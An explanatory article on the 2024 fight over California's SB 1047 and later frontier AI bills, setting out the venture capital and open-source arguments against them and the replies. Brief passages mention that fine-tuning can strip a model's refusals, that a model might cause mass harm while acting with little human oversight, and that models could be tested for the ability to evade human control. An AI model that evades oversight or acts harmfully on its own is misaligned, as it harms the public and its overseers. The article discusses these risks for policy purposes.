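# Opposition to frontier AI safety bills from venture capital and open-source advocates

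## Frontier AI safety bills and the sides in the dispute

Frontier AI safety bills would typically require developers of the most capable AI models to test them for dangerous abilities before release, publish a safety plan and report serious incidents to the state. The best-known American example is California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which the state legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later. Venture capital firms, startup founders, open-source developers and some academics campaigned against it. Their objections and the supporters' replies have recurred in debates over most frontier AI bills since.

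### Models, computing power and open release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, gave the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was still developing that summer. A model at the frontier one year is unremarkable a few years later. Because a law needs a measurable definition, legislators have mostly settled on the amount of computation used in training.

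A model consists largely of numbers called weights. Training runs enormous quantities of data through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). SB 1047 set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The bill defined a large computing cluster as a set of linked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. The smallest such cluster, running at its maximum, would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 FLOP, and real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum. When the bill appeared, Senator Scott Wiener's office said in *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence* that such a training run would cost over $100 million and produce a system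 substantially more powerful than any in existence.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model to change its behaviour or skills. A law firm might train a general model on a few thousand of its own contracts so that the model drafts in the firm's style. Fine-tuning usually costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did. It can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, so the drafters of safety bills have had to decide who is responsible for a model after someone else has altered it.

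An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. People often call these models "open source", although their developers may keep the training data and code private. Meta released Llama 3 this way in April 2024 and had counted 20 million downloads by August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). Meta could not change or withdraw the copies that others had downloaded, whereas OpenAI ran the models behind ChatGPT on its own servers and could change or withdraw them at any time.

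### What SB 1047 required

In its final form, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) addressed the developers of "covered models": roughly, models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million worth of computing to train, along with very expensive fine-tuned versions of them. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", and it listed them:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
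- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in ways that would be a serious crime if a person did them;
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

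Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the means to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the developer's safeguards, its procedure for testing whether the model or altered versions of it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the conditions under which the developer would shut the model down. The legislature let companies decide most of the technical content but required commitments specific enough for an outsider to check whether the companies had kept them. A developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets, confidential information and public safety, and show the full version to the state attorney general on request.

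A second set of duties applied before a developer released a model or used it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model. A senior officer had to sign a statement of compliance for the attorney general within 30 days of a first release, and the company had to submit a new one every year. Developers had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the attorney general within 72 hours. From January 2026, they also had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit report.

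"Full shutdown" meant halting the training of a covered model and stopping every copy and derivative that the developer controlled. Critics called this provision a kill switch. Amendments added the words about control, which are important for open-weight models because most copies of those models are on other people's computers.

The attorney general was to enforce the bill through civil suits. For a violation that caused death, bodily harm or property damage, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for a later violation. For a model with $100 million of training compute, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the attorney general could sue only once critical harm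 was imminent or had already occurred. That is close to right for the large penalties, but the attorney general could also seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, over any violation, even without harm or a threat of it. Anthropic (2024), which develops the Claude models, read the provision the same way in its August letter to Newsom.

The bill's other provisions drew less attention. It would have barred developers from stopping or punishing employees who took safety concerns to the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner, and required developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with one seat for the open-source community, would have approved updates to the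 compute thresholds. The bill would also have set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to computing power for research. The CalCompute provision would have taken effect only if the legislature funded it.

### From introduction to veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Its official sponsors, which in California can be advocacy groups, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth organisation Encode Justice and Economic Security California. The first version defined covered models by computing power alone, and a later version added the $100 million test. The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May. Economic Security California Action (2024) welcomed the result as a step towards technology that serves the public interest.

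The opposition grew loud only after that vote. In June the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published an open letter against the bill. Wiener answered the firm and the startup accelerator Y Combinator with a public letter that, Goldman reported, accused them of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements". Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken the country's lead in technology.

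Wiener amended the bill throughout the summer. An amendment on 20 June limited the shutdown requirement for derivative models to those the developer controlled. The largest revision came on 15 August, in the Assembly's appropriations committee. It removed the penalty of perjury for false statements to the state, dropped a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division, and replaced the duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar legal standard of reasonable care. It also limited the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the changes "appear to be more about optics than substance". Also on 15 August, eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom urging him to veto the bill.

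The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day, 30 to 9. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced slightly different counts: 49 to 15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and 29 to 9 after the Senate vote. The bill reached the governor on 9 September.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, chiefly because it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored where and how people used them (Newsom, 2024). He agreed with Senator Scott Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". The legislature did not override the veto.

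Four later developments carry the dispute forward:

- Newsom signed SB 53, a second Wiener bill that relies mainly on public disclosure, in September 2025.
- New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, which sets safety and reporting duties for frontier developers, in December 2025.
- Opponents of state rules have sought federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, and President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws.
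- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill of September 2026, takes aim at the development of AI far more capable than any human.

Wiener won a seat in the US House of Representatives in November 2026 (Gage 2026, *The AI factions*).

### The main actors

The dispute did not divide neatly by party or between industry and its critics. A Democratic governor vetoed the bill, which Democrats had written. Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill and Yann LeCun opposed it. Google and Meta sent Wiener letters of concern, and OpenAI argued that regulation should be left to the federal government, as ThePrint reported. The table lists each main actor's role in 2024.

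| Actor | Role in 2024 | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) | Venture capital firm with investments in AI startups | Opposed |
| Y Combinator | Startup accelerator, led by Garry Tan | Opposed |
| Meta | Developer of the open-weight Llama models | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Developer of ChatGPT | Opposed; preferred federal rules |
| AI Alliance | Coalition of companies and research institutions for open AI development, launched by IBM and Meta | Opposed |
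| Fei-Fei Li | Stanford professor, co-director of its Institute for Human-Centered AI | Opposed |
| Andrew Ng | Co-founder of the research group Google Brain, investor in AI startups | Opposed |
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist at Meta | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Developer of the Claude models | Sought amendments, then cautiously favourable |
| Scott Wiener | State senator for San Francisco | Author of the bill |
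| Yoshua Bengio | Professor at the Université de Montréal | Supported |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, formerly at Google | Supported |

Both camps have claimed Anthropic as an ally. In June 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a podcast interview that regulation of this kind was coming too early. On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did "not support SB 1047 in its current form" but would support the bill if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic proposed. The company objected to the state judging the content of safety plans in advance. Under its proposal, developers would have to publish a plan and be honest about it, and a poor plan would count against them in court if a catastrophe followed.

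Wiener accepted some of Anthropic's proposed changes. The amended bill dropped the Frontier Model Division and most of the state's power to penalise companies before any harm occurred. It kept the customer checks for computing clusters and the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Amodei described the new text as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". He wrote that Anthropic now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was "not certain of this". He set out the arguments on each side and did not ask Newsom to sign. A year later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 outright and contrasted its disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill.

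## The venture capital case against the bills

Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies and make most of their money from the few that grow very large. Their main argument against SB 1047 was that it would make it harder for new companies to compete in AI. In June 2024, Y Combinator sent the chairs of two Assembly committees a letter signed by more than 140 startup founders, according to Geek News Central's *‘Little Tech’ Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento* (2024). a16z made the case most fully in a 14-page letter to Wiener on 2 August. The National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the industry's trade body, sent its own letter on 6 August.

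### From compliance costs to market power

The argument starts with compliance costs, which hardly vary with company size. SB 1047 required a developer of any size to have a written safety protocol, a testing programme, yearly reviews and an outside auditor. If this cost $2 million a year (an invented figure), a startup with $20 million in the bank would spend a tenth of its money on compliance, while a company with $200 billion in annual revenue would spend a thousandth of one percent of that revenue. a16z wrote that large software companies already have "armies of lawyers", while AI startups spend most of their money on computing power and would have to hire expensive outside counsel. In its *SB 1047 Letter of Opposition* (2024), NVCA likewise predicted an "outsized impact" on small teams.

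Another objection was that the bill made liability uncertain. An investor can allow for a known cost in the price it pays for shares, but has no good way to price a duty that no court has interpreted. The bill's July text required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, but specified only that this did not mean certainty. a16z conceded that courts might eventually settle the meaning, but argued that developers would hold back in the meantime, during the years that mattered most for AI. Startups and their auditors also had no standard AI safety tests to rely on. Y Combinator objected to the principle as well as the wording. In a passage quoted in Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill*, it wrote that responsibility for misuse belonged to the people who abused a model, not the company that built it. It argued that developers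 often cannot foresee every use of a model, so making them liable could "discourage investment in AI research".

If small companies pay proportionately more and find it harder to raise money, large companies benefit, even if they dislike the law. Anjney Midha, then a general partner at a16z, called SB 1047 a "regressive tax on AI innovation". In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024) predicted that big companies would use their lobbyists to shape the bill's definitions, and that startups and academics would have no say.

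The premise about fixed costs is hard to dispute, but SB 1047's duties applied only at $100 million or more of spending on training compute. A company below that threshold would have paid nothing, while its largest rivals paid. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, described the developers in scope as "only large labs, not startups". Even for a company at the threshold, the hypothetical $2 million would be 2 percent of what it had spent on computing for a single model.

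The firm's first answer was that the threshold would not keep startups exempt, because some had already raised well over $100 million and the bill also covered modified versions of large models. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, a later a16z policy statement, gives the life of the firm's funds as 10 to 20 years, so a firm investing in 2024 had reason to care about who the law would cover in 2034. Its second answer was that many startups build their products on a larger company's model and could suddenly lose access if the attorney general obtained an order to shut that model down. ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* noted that the signatories of Y Combinator's letter included healthcare and finance companies. The bill would probably have affected such businesses mostly through the price and availability of the models they rented.

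Neither a16z's letter nor the NVCA's estimated what compliance would cost, so the size of these effects is guesswork. a16z expected much of the cost to come from a risk certification signed under penalty of perjury, but Wiener removed that penalty two weeks later. Part of the NVCA's letter objected to wording that had already been replaced. It quoted a duty to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a "hazardous capability", whereas a16z's letter, written four days earlier, quoted the newer wording about reasonable assurance and critical harm. The bill kept the yearly audit, and the fixed-cost argument against it still applied to any startup large enough to train a covered model.

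### Would companies leave California?

Y Combinator warned that companies elsewhere would escape the bill, creating "a massive incentive to move this innovation out of California". The NVCA wrote that more than 4,200 Californian AI startups had raised $159 billion since 2020, and that even a slight migration could hurt public revenue because the state budget depends heavily on capital gains taxes.

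Wiener replied that leaving California would not exempt a developer, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in the state, as its data privacy law did. A laboratory could avoid the duties only by giving up customers in what he described as the world's fifth-largest economy. He added that people had predicted an exodus after earlier Californian regulations and after the pandemic-era enthusiasm for Miami and Austin, and that San Francisco had quickly come "roaring back".

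a16z's legal argument was stronger than Wiener acknowledged. The firm pointed out that SB 1047 never mentioned doing business in California. Courts presume that a state's laws don't apply outside its borders unless the legislature indicates otherwise, so they might have applied the bill only to work done inside the state. A company could then have trained its models in Texas and sold them in Los Angeles without meeting the bill's requirements. California's privacy law includes a doing-business test in its definitions. Wiener could have added one to SB 1047 with a short amendment, so the gap was more a reason to fix the bill than to reject it.

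The firm's evidence that companies would leave California was weaker. It cited moves and major new sites by Apple, HP and Tesla in other states, a ranking that put California ninth for new technology businesses in 2023, and the loss of technology jobs in San Francisco and San Jose. All of this happened before SB 1047, and none of it separates the effect of regulation from that of rents, taxes or the layoffs that followed the pandemic boom. The firm also noted that Apple and Meta were withholding AI products from the European Union because of its rules, though the article it cited on Apple concerned the EU's competition law for large platforms. Both companies were withholding products from a market whose law would apply to them even though they were based elsewhere, and Wiener said his bill would work the same way. If so, Californians risked getting some models late or never, but companies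 would have had little reason to move their offices.

### Competition with China

a16z told Wiener that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" with the best American models, and that this made 2024 the worst possible time for new burdens. The firm claimed on its campaign website that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI development", according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. Midha called the bill a kind of asymmetric warfare that America was proposing to wage against itself.

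The argument about competition with China counts against a particular bill only if the bill would slow American developers enough to matter and leave their Chinese rivals alone. Wiener disputed that his bill would slow developers, writing that the large laboratories had already promised the White House that they would test their models for safety and that his bill turned those promises into law. That is a fair reply about testing, but it is less convincing about the lawyers, auditors and possible lawsuits that come with a legal duty, which are the costs a16z was complaining about. The bill would mostly leave Chinese rivals alone, since a California attorney general would have trouble enforcing anything against a laboratory in Hangzhou.

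Security is also an argument for SB 1047, which would have made developers protect their models against theft. A foreign rival that steals a model's weights gets the product of a training run that cost more than $100 million. The investors did not weigh this benefit in their letters.

The firm has since tied the China argument more closely to startups and open models. In *a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) told the White House that startups had an important role in keeping America competitive. One difficulty with extending the argument to open models is that anyone in China can download an American open-weight model. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) respond in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* that the contest is shifting from who has the best model to who supplies the models that everyone else builds on. If they are right,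 a developer in Shenzhen who builds on American weights adds to American influence. The argument is then strongest against rules that discourage open release, and much weaker against rules such as those requiring a company that keeps its weights private to report a security breach.

### Existing criminal law

Because federal law already makes it a crime to build weapons of mass destruction, develop bioweapons or carry out large cyberattacks, a16z argued that a law aimed at AI would bring "little marginal benefit". It said the state should punish bad conduct and leave the technology alone. Midha wanted "zero liability at the model layer", and compared the bill to blaming a carmaker for crashes by drivers who had modified their cars.

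Criminal law of this kind punishes the attacker, usually after the attack. SB 1047 dealt with the precautions of companies that did not intend harm but whose products might help someone who did. Societies often want both kinds of rule. For example, arson is a crime, and cities still require fire exits. Punishment also deters poorly when the attacker expects to die or lives beyond the reach of American courts. It does not help when a model causes serious damage while acting largely on its own, one of the harms SB 1047 listed.

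The stronger version of the claim rests on civil law. Wiener, who wanted to show that his bill added little, stressed that victims could already sue any developer, large or small, whose model contributed to harm. He also said that the attorney general could sue under SB 1047 only after a catastrophe, which was not true of the July text. a16z, which wanted to show that the bill added a great deal, replied that existing liability was narrow because software contracts usually bar negligence claims for purely economic loss. That reply undercuts the firm's other claim, because if developers face little liability today, existing law gives them little reason to take precautions. The contract rule also would not stop a suit by someone injured in a chemical attack, who has no contract with the developer and has lost more than money.

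The firm's later statements leave more room for new law. In its federal roadmap, a16z accepts that Congress may need to fill gaps where existing law does not account for some uses of AI. It also accepts that AI could let many more people attack critical infrastructure, which only the most sophisticated groups do today, although it expects defenders to benefit too. The older argument still circulates. In the July 2026 a16z podcast *Steven Sinofsky*, Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) discussed why existing laws may already address many of the risks people attribute to AI.

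### Baptists, bootleggers and incumbents

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of a16z, uses a theory borrowed from the American economist Bruce Yandle to explain why sincere campaigns for safety end up helping large companies. Yandle observed in 1983 that bans on Sunday alcohol sales drew support from both Baptists and bootleggers. The Baptists wanted the bans on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to act. The bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, profited because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day.

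In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen compared supporters of AI regulation to the Baptists and bootleggers who backed Prohibition. The Baptists were people who fear an AI catastrophe, and the bootleggers were heads of AI companies who would profit if regulation shut out startups and open-source competitors. He expected the bootleggers to win because they know what they want from a law and have the staff to get it. His example was banking after the 2008 crisis, when reforms meant to restrain the biggest banks left them even bigger.

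Andreessen had applied similar reasoning well before anyone proposed an AI safety bill. When Utah tried to ban Zenefits, an online benefits broker that a16z had invested in, he called it a "classic example of regulatory capture", meaning that established companies had turned regulation to their own advantage. a16z's *How ‘Regulatory Capture’ Benefits Incumbents… and Hurts Consumers* (2014) reproduces the post.

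SB 1047 had many "Baptists", who sincerely believed in regulation, but it is hard to identify any "bootleggers", who stood to profit from it. OpenAI opposed the bill. A legislative analysis cited by Transformer listed IBM as fully opposed, Google as opposed unless the bill was amended, and Meta as having concerns. Transformer found that no Big Tech company had publicly supported the bill. It also found that Apple, Microsoft and Amazon belonged to trade groups lobbying against it, although members do not always share a trade group's position. a16z told Wiener that his bill had provoked pushback from "nearly every major developer and investor in the AI ecosystem". It used the incumbents' opposition as evidence against the bill, but a few pages later said the bill would help big technology companies at the expense of startups.

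A rule that costs a large company $10 million can still benefit it by keeping out a competitor that would have taken $100 million of its sales. Companies also misjudge their interests, and OpenAI's preference for federal rules does not show what it would have sought from Congress. But the big developers had strong reason to work out whether SB 1047 would protect them, and they lobbied against it. Their opposition makes it very unlikely that they were behind the bill, and it is decent evidence that they did not expect to gain from it.

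The theory fits events in 2026 better, when a leading developer wrote rules for its own industry and an investor complained that they would reach startups. On 16 October Politico published a draft federal safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. It treated models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, warned that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

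Safety advocates were angry too, for a different reason. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than a rival bill in the House of Representatives and read like the company's "business interests winning out over its purported safety concerns". In Andreessen's terms, these critics were roughly the Baptists, objecting to a draft written by the bootleggers. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft put policy ideas the company had advocated for months into legislative language. The company then said it would revise the text, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. So far, the episode shows that an incumbent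 tried to shape a law and that both camps noticed the attempt.

### What the investors would accept

By 2026 a16z was asking Congress to legislate. Its roadmap proposes a national standard under which developers of the more powerful base models would disclose who built the model, when it was released, what period its training data covers, and its intended uses, languages and licence terms. A federal technical office could test models for national security risks, such as help with biological weapons or the ability to evade human control. The required disclosures do not include the safety plans and risk assessments that SB 1047 called for.

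The fixed-cost argument explains most of these choices. a16z writes that startups, unlike large companies, cannot absorb the cost of disclosure rules, and quotes the former White House official Jennifer Pahlka's line that "paperwork favors the powerful". In April 2026 two of its policy staff, Matt Perault and Collin McCune, objected to mandatory audits and impact assessments for the same reason. In a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, McCune also described how regulatory capture might work. The ten biggest laboratories would write the benchmarks that a model must pass, a regulator would approve them, and a new company would have to meet standards that its competitors designed. In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) extended the cost argument to differing state laws, which they said favour "deep-pocketed platforms" that can afford to follow all of them.

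A legislator who takes the argument seriously can reject these conclusions and write duties that increase with a company's size. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July 2026 with Democratic support, sets different requirements for developers of different sizes. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quoted Franklin saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". Companies that must have an audit would still bear its cost, but tiers let Congress keep audits for the largest developers while exempting a startup that has just trained its first model.

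### "Little Tech" and the investors' interests

The investors called the companies they wanted to protect "Little Tech". Politico's June 2024 newsletter on Y Combinator's letter was headlined *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento*. Two weeks later, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) defined the phrase in *The Little Tech Agenda* as "our term for tech startups, as contrasted to Big Tech incumbents". They promised to back politicians of either party who supported Little Tech and to oppose those who did not.

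The "Little Tech" label is politically effective because it turns a dispute over safety duties into one between small companies and giants. Andreessen and Horowitz also used it for complaints that have little to do with AI or company size, including cryptocurrency enforcement, a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, and regulators who stopped large companies from buying startups. Selling startups to large companies is one of the main ways venture capitalists make money, and it makes those companies larger. Karpf (2024) criticised the agenda in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*. In November 2024 a16z issued a joint statement on AI policy with the leaders of Microsoft, one of the largest incumbents.

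Both a16z and Y Combinator had a clear financial interest in opposing the bills. In August 2024 a16z had over $35 billion in committed capital and held stakes in nearly 100 AI companies. About half the startups that Y Combinator supported were working on AI. Rules that raised those companies' costs or deterred later investors would have reduced the value of both firms' holdings. Their interests also extended beyond small companies. Both held shares in OpenAI, according to Transformer, and Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) noted that Andreessen has long had a seat on Meta's board. Regulation of consumer products also matters to a16z. Johnston's *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (2026) surveyed 18 of the firm's most controversial investments, including AI companion apps and gambling platforms.

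None of this makes the argument wrong. Anyone can check the text of SB 1047 to see whether it mentioned doing business in California. People with money at stake are often the first to find such gaps, because they pay lawyers to look. A financial interest matters more when a claim rests on the speaker's word, as with a16z's forecast that developers would "likely" leave the state or Midha's that "most startups" would have to move. Those forecasts need outside evidence before they deserve much confidence. The same caution applies to Anthropic's claims about what a safety law would cost, and to Andreessen's theory itself. Evidence that someone would profit from a rule is a good reason to read the draft closely, but it doesn't prove the rule is bad.

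## The open-source and academic case against the bills

Open-source developers, university researchers and members of Congress also opposed SB 1047. Most of them had no startup investments to protect. They feared that large companies would stop releasing the models that much public research and free software depend on.

The AI Alliance published *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* in May 2024. Three more objections followed within three days in August. Fei-Fei Li published *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem* (2024) in Fortune. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, sent Wiener a letter (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) sent him a joint letter. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a research group that trains open models, and Hugging Face runs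 the main website for sharing them.

A group from the University of California wrote a letter calling SB 1047 an attempt to solve "questionably real problems using scientifically unfounded methods". Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, a collection of opponents' statements, counts 43 Californian academics, 21 academics from elsewhere and six people from industry among the signers. The Californians came from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California, according to CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce. Caltech staff and alumni wrote separately that "burdensome and unrealistic regulations" threatened their research.

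Some of these critics had commercial ties. IBM and Meta had launched the AI Alliance, Yann LeCun worked for Meta, and a16z had funded Li's startup, as TIME reported. In September LeCun also signed a letter organised by the bill's opponents, *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* (Stoica, Gonzalez, Zaharia et al., 2024). Its first three signers were Berkeley professors, but most of the 228 names belonged to founders, executives and investors, including a16z partners. At least four people signed twice.

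Academics also disagreed with one another about SB1047. Some opposed it, but more than two dozen people at Berkeley signed Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues' *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* (2024).

### Models that universities cannot afford to train

Lofgren wrote that smaller companies have advanced models only because bigger companies make them available. Universities depend on bigger companies in the same way, because training a model near the frontier costs far more than a university laboratory can spend. Researchers can pay to send questions to a closed model, but they see only its answers. To study what happens inside a model, or how further training changes it, they need the weights. They also need a copy that stays the same, because nobody can repeat an experiment on a model that its owner has replaced.

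This work therefore depends on a few companies choosing to publish weights. Lofgren expected those companies to stop releasing open models if the law held them responsible for what other people did with the models. That would hurt university research, even though the law didn't apply to universities.

Li also asked how universities would train the next generation if students could not study open-weight models, and predicted a "death knell" for academic AI. Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley told Newsom that open models were essential for research, "including work on AI safety". A coalition letter published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the same point about interpretability, the study of how models work internally.

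Li overstated her case. She relied heavily on the claim that a "kill switch" could delete the programs people build on, but in June Wiener had limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, pointed this out in an open letter to her. Li conceded that academic models fell below the bill's threshold, but worried that they would cross it if public funding grew. A university would have to spend $100 million on computing for a single model to cross it.

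The critics had good evidence that open models are useful. Within weeks of Llama 3's release, people had uploaded more than 600 modified versions to Hugging Face, according to the AI Alliance. It also cited a model for satellite and map data from IBM and NASA, and the StarCoder programming models, which came from a community of 1,200 people in more than 60 countries. Mozilla and its co-signers cited open models for medicine and chemistry. But the AI Alliance wrote that nobody had yet openly released a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, so the bill would have covered none of these models. Any loss would have come later, as open models grew. The coalition letter called this a "gradual legislated phasing out" of open models near the frontier.

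Liability could have led companies to keep model weights private even when releasing them would have done more good than harm. A company that gives a model away gets only a small share of the benefits, with the rest going to students, startups and other researchers, but it bears all the legal risk. It might therefore withhold the weights to avoid even a lawsuit it expected to win. Russell and colleagues argued that liability would change a company's decision only if the company itself thought the risk of catastrophe was too high, but this overlooks the company's incentive to avoid lawsuits.

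In return, the bill offered universities CalCompute, a public computing cluster that both Lofgren and Mozilla's group welcomed. The cluster would help researchers run and train their own models, but it would not give them the weights of frontier models that developers had decided not to release.

### Inspection by outsiders

Open-source software has a good reputation for security partly because anyone can read the code and report a fault. The AI Alliance argued that the same applies to models. Outsiders with access to the weights can find weaknesses the developer missed, and their findings can help secure closed models too. A company's testers have deadlines and a limited range of experience. A researcher in Nairobi might notice, for instance, that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Swahili. Mozilla and its co-signers added that regulators and civil society groups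 can more easily check whether an open model complies with the law.

The comparison with software has limits. A programmer can find and correct a faulty line of code, but nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights that way. Inspectors have to experiment, and the faults they find may have no clean repair.

Old copies of a model are a bigger problem. People who run an outdated web browser are usually the ones at risk, so they have a reason to install the corrected version, but someone who wants a model's help with a cyberattack has every reason to keep the version that provides it. Inspecting a model after release therefore does more to improve the next model than to protect the public from the current one.

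Developers could get many of the same benefits by giving outside researchers the weights before a general release. Unlike open release, however, this would let the developer choose its own inspectors and deny further access to a researcher who publishes something embarrassing.

### Attackers and defenders

Another argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect threats, simulate attacks and respond. Technology companies made this argument in a July 2026 joint statement, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). CrowdStrike, a large cybersecurity company, was among the first signers. Open weights also let a defender such as a hospital run the model on its own machines, without sending patient records or a list of its security holes to another company.

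The argument is strongest in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders look for the same flaws and a defender who finds one first can fix it. Even there, many organisations take months to install updates, and an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. The argument is weak for biological weapons. If a model helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, giving doctors the same model does not produce a vaccine in time.

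Defenders could also get strong models without open release, because developers of closed models can give security teams early access. The defenders would then depend on the developer and its government, whereas no government can switch off a copy of an open model that a bank already runs on its own computers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thought that what had happened to Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, made fears of limits on open models reasonable too.

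### Concentration of power

If a few companies control all the best models, they decide who may use them, at what price and for what purposes. They can also change or withdraw a model that thousands of businesses rely on. In a later statement calling for a veto, the AI Alliance warned that SB 1047 would "increase reliance on proprietary systems". The 2026 statement added the security concern that a world that relies on a few closed models has "single points of failure", where one breach or breakdown affects everyone.

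LeCun has long defended open release, and he dismissed the fears behind the bill. "Policy makers should not listen to fringe AI doomers," he wrote in a post that Context Fund collected. If catastrophic risk is imaginary, nothing needs to be weighed against the dangers of concentration. Hinton and Bengio considered the risk real, so the disagreement about openness was partly about how dangerous future models would be.

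Bengio replied to Li in the Fortune article *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024). His argument also bears on the concentration of power, because a company that publishes a model makes a decision that affects everyone and that nobody else can reverse. Bengio wanted a democratic process, not "whichever AI company is most reckless or overconfident", to set the balance of risks and benefits.

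Open release also leaves users dependent on large companies for the next model, since a developer that has published three generations of weights can keep the fourth to itself. Running the largest models takes costly hardware as well, and Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune that wider use of open models could increase sales of chips from firms like Nvidia. Users do gain security over the copy they already have, because the developer cannot raise its price, change its behaviour or take it away.

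### A release cannot be recalled

Russell and colleagues, many of whom worked with open models daily, wrote that an open-weight model "can never be taken back" after release. This permanence protects users, but it is also the strongest reason for caution. Thieves may steal closed weights and users may trick closed models, but the developers can still respond in some ways, such as by blocking an abusive customer.

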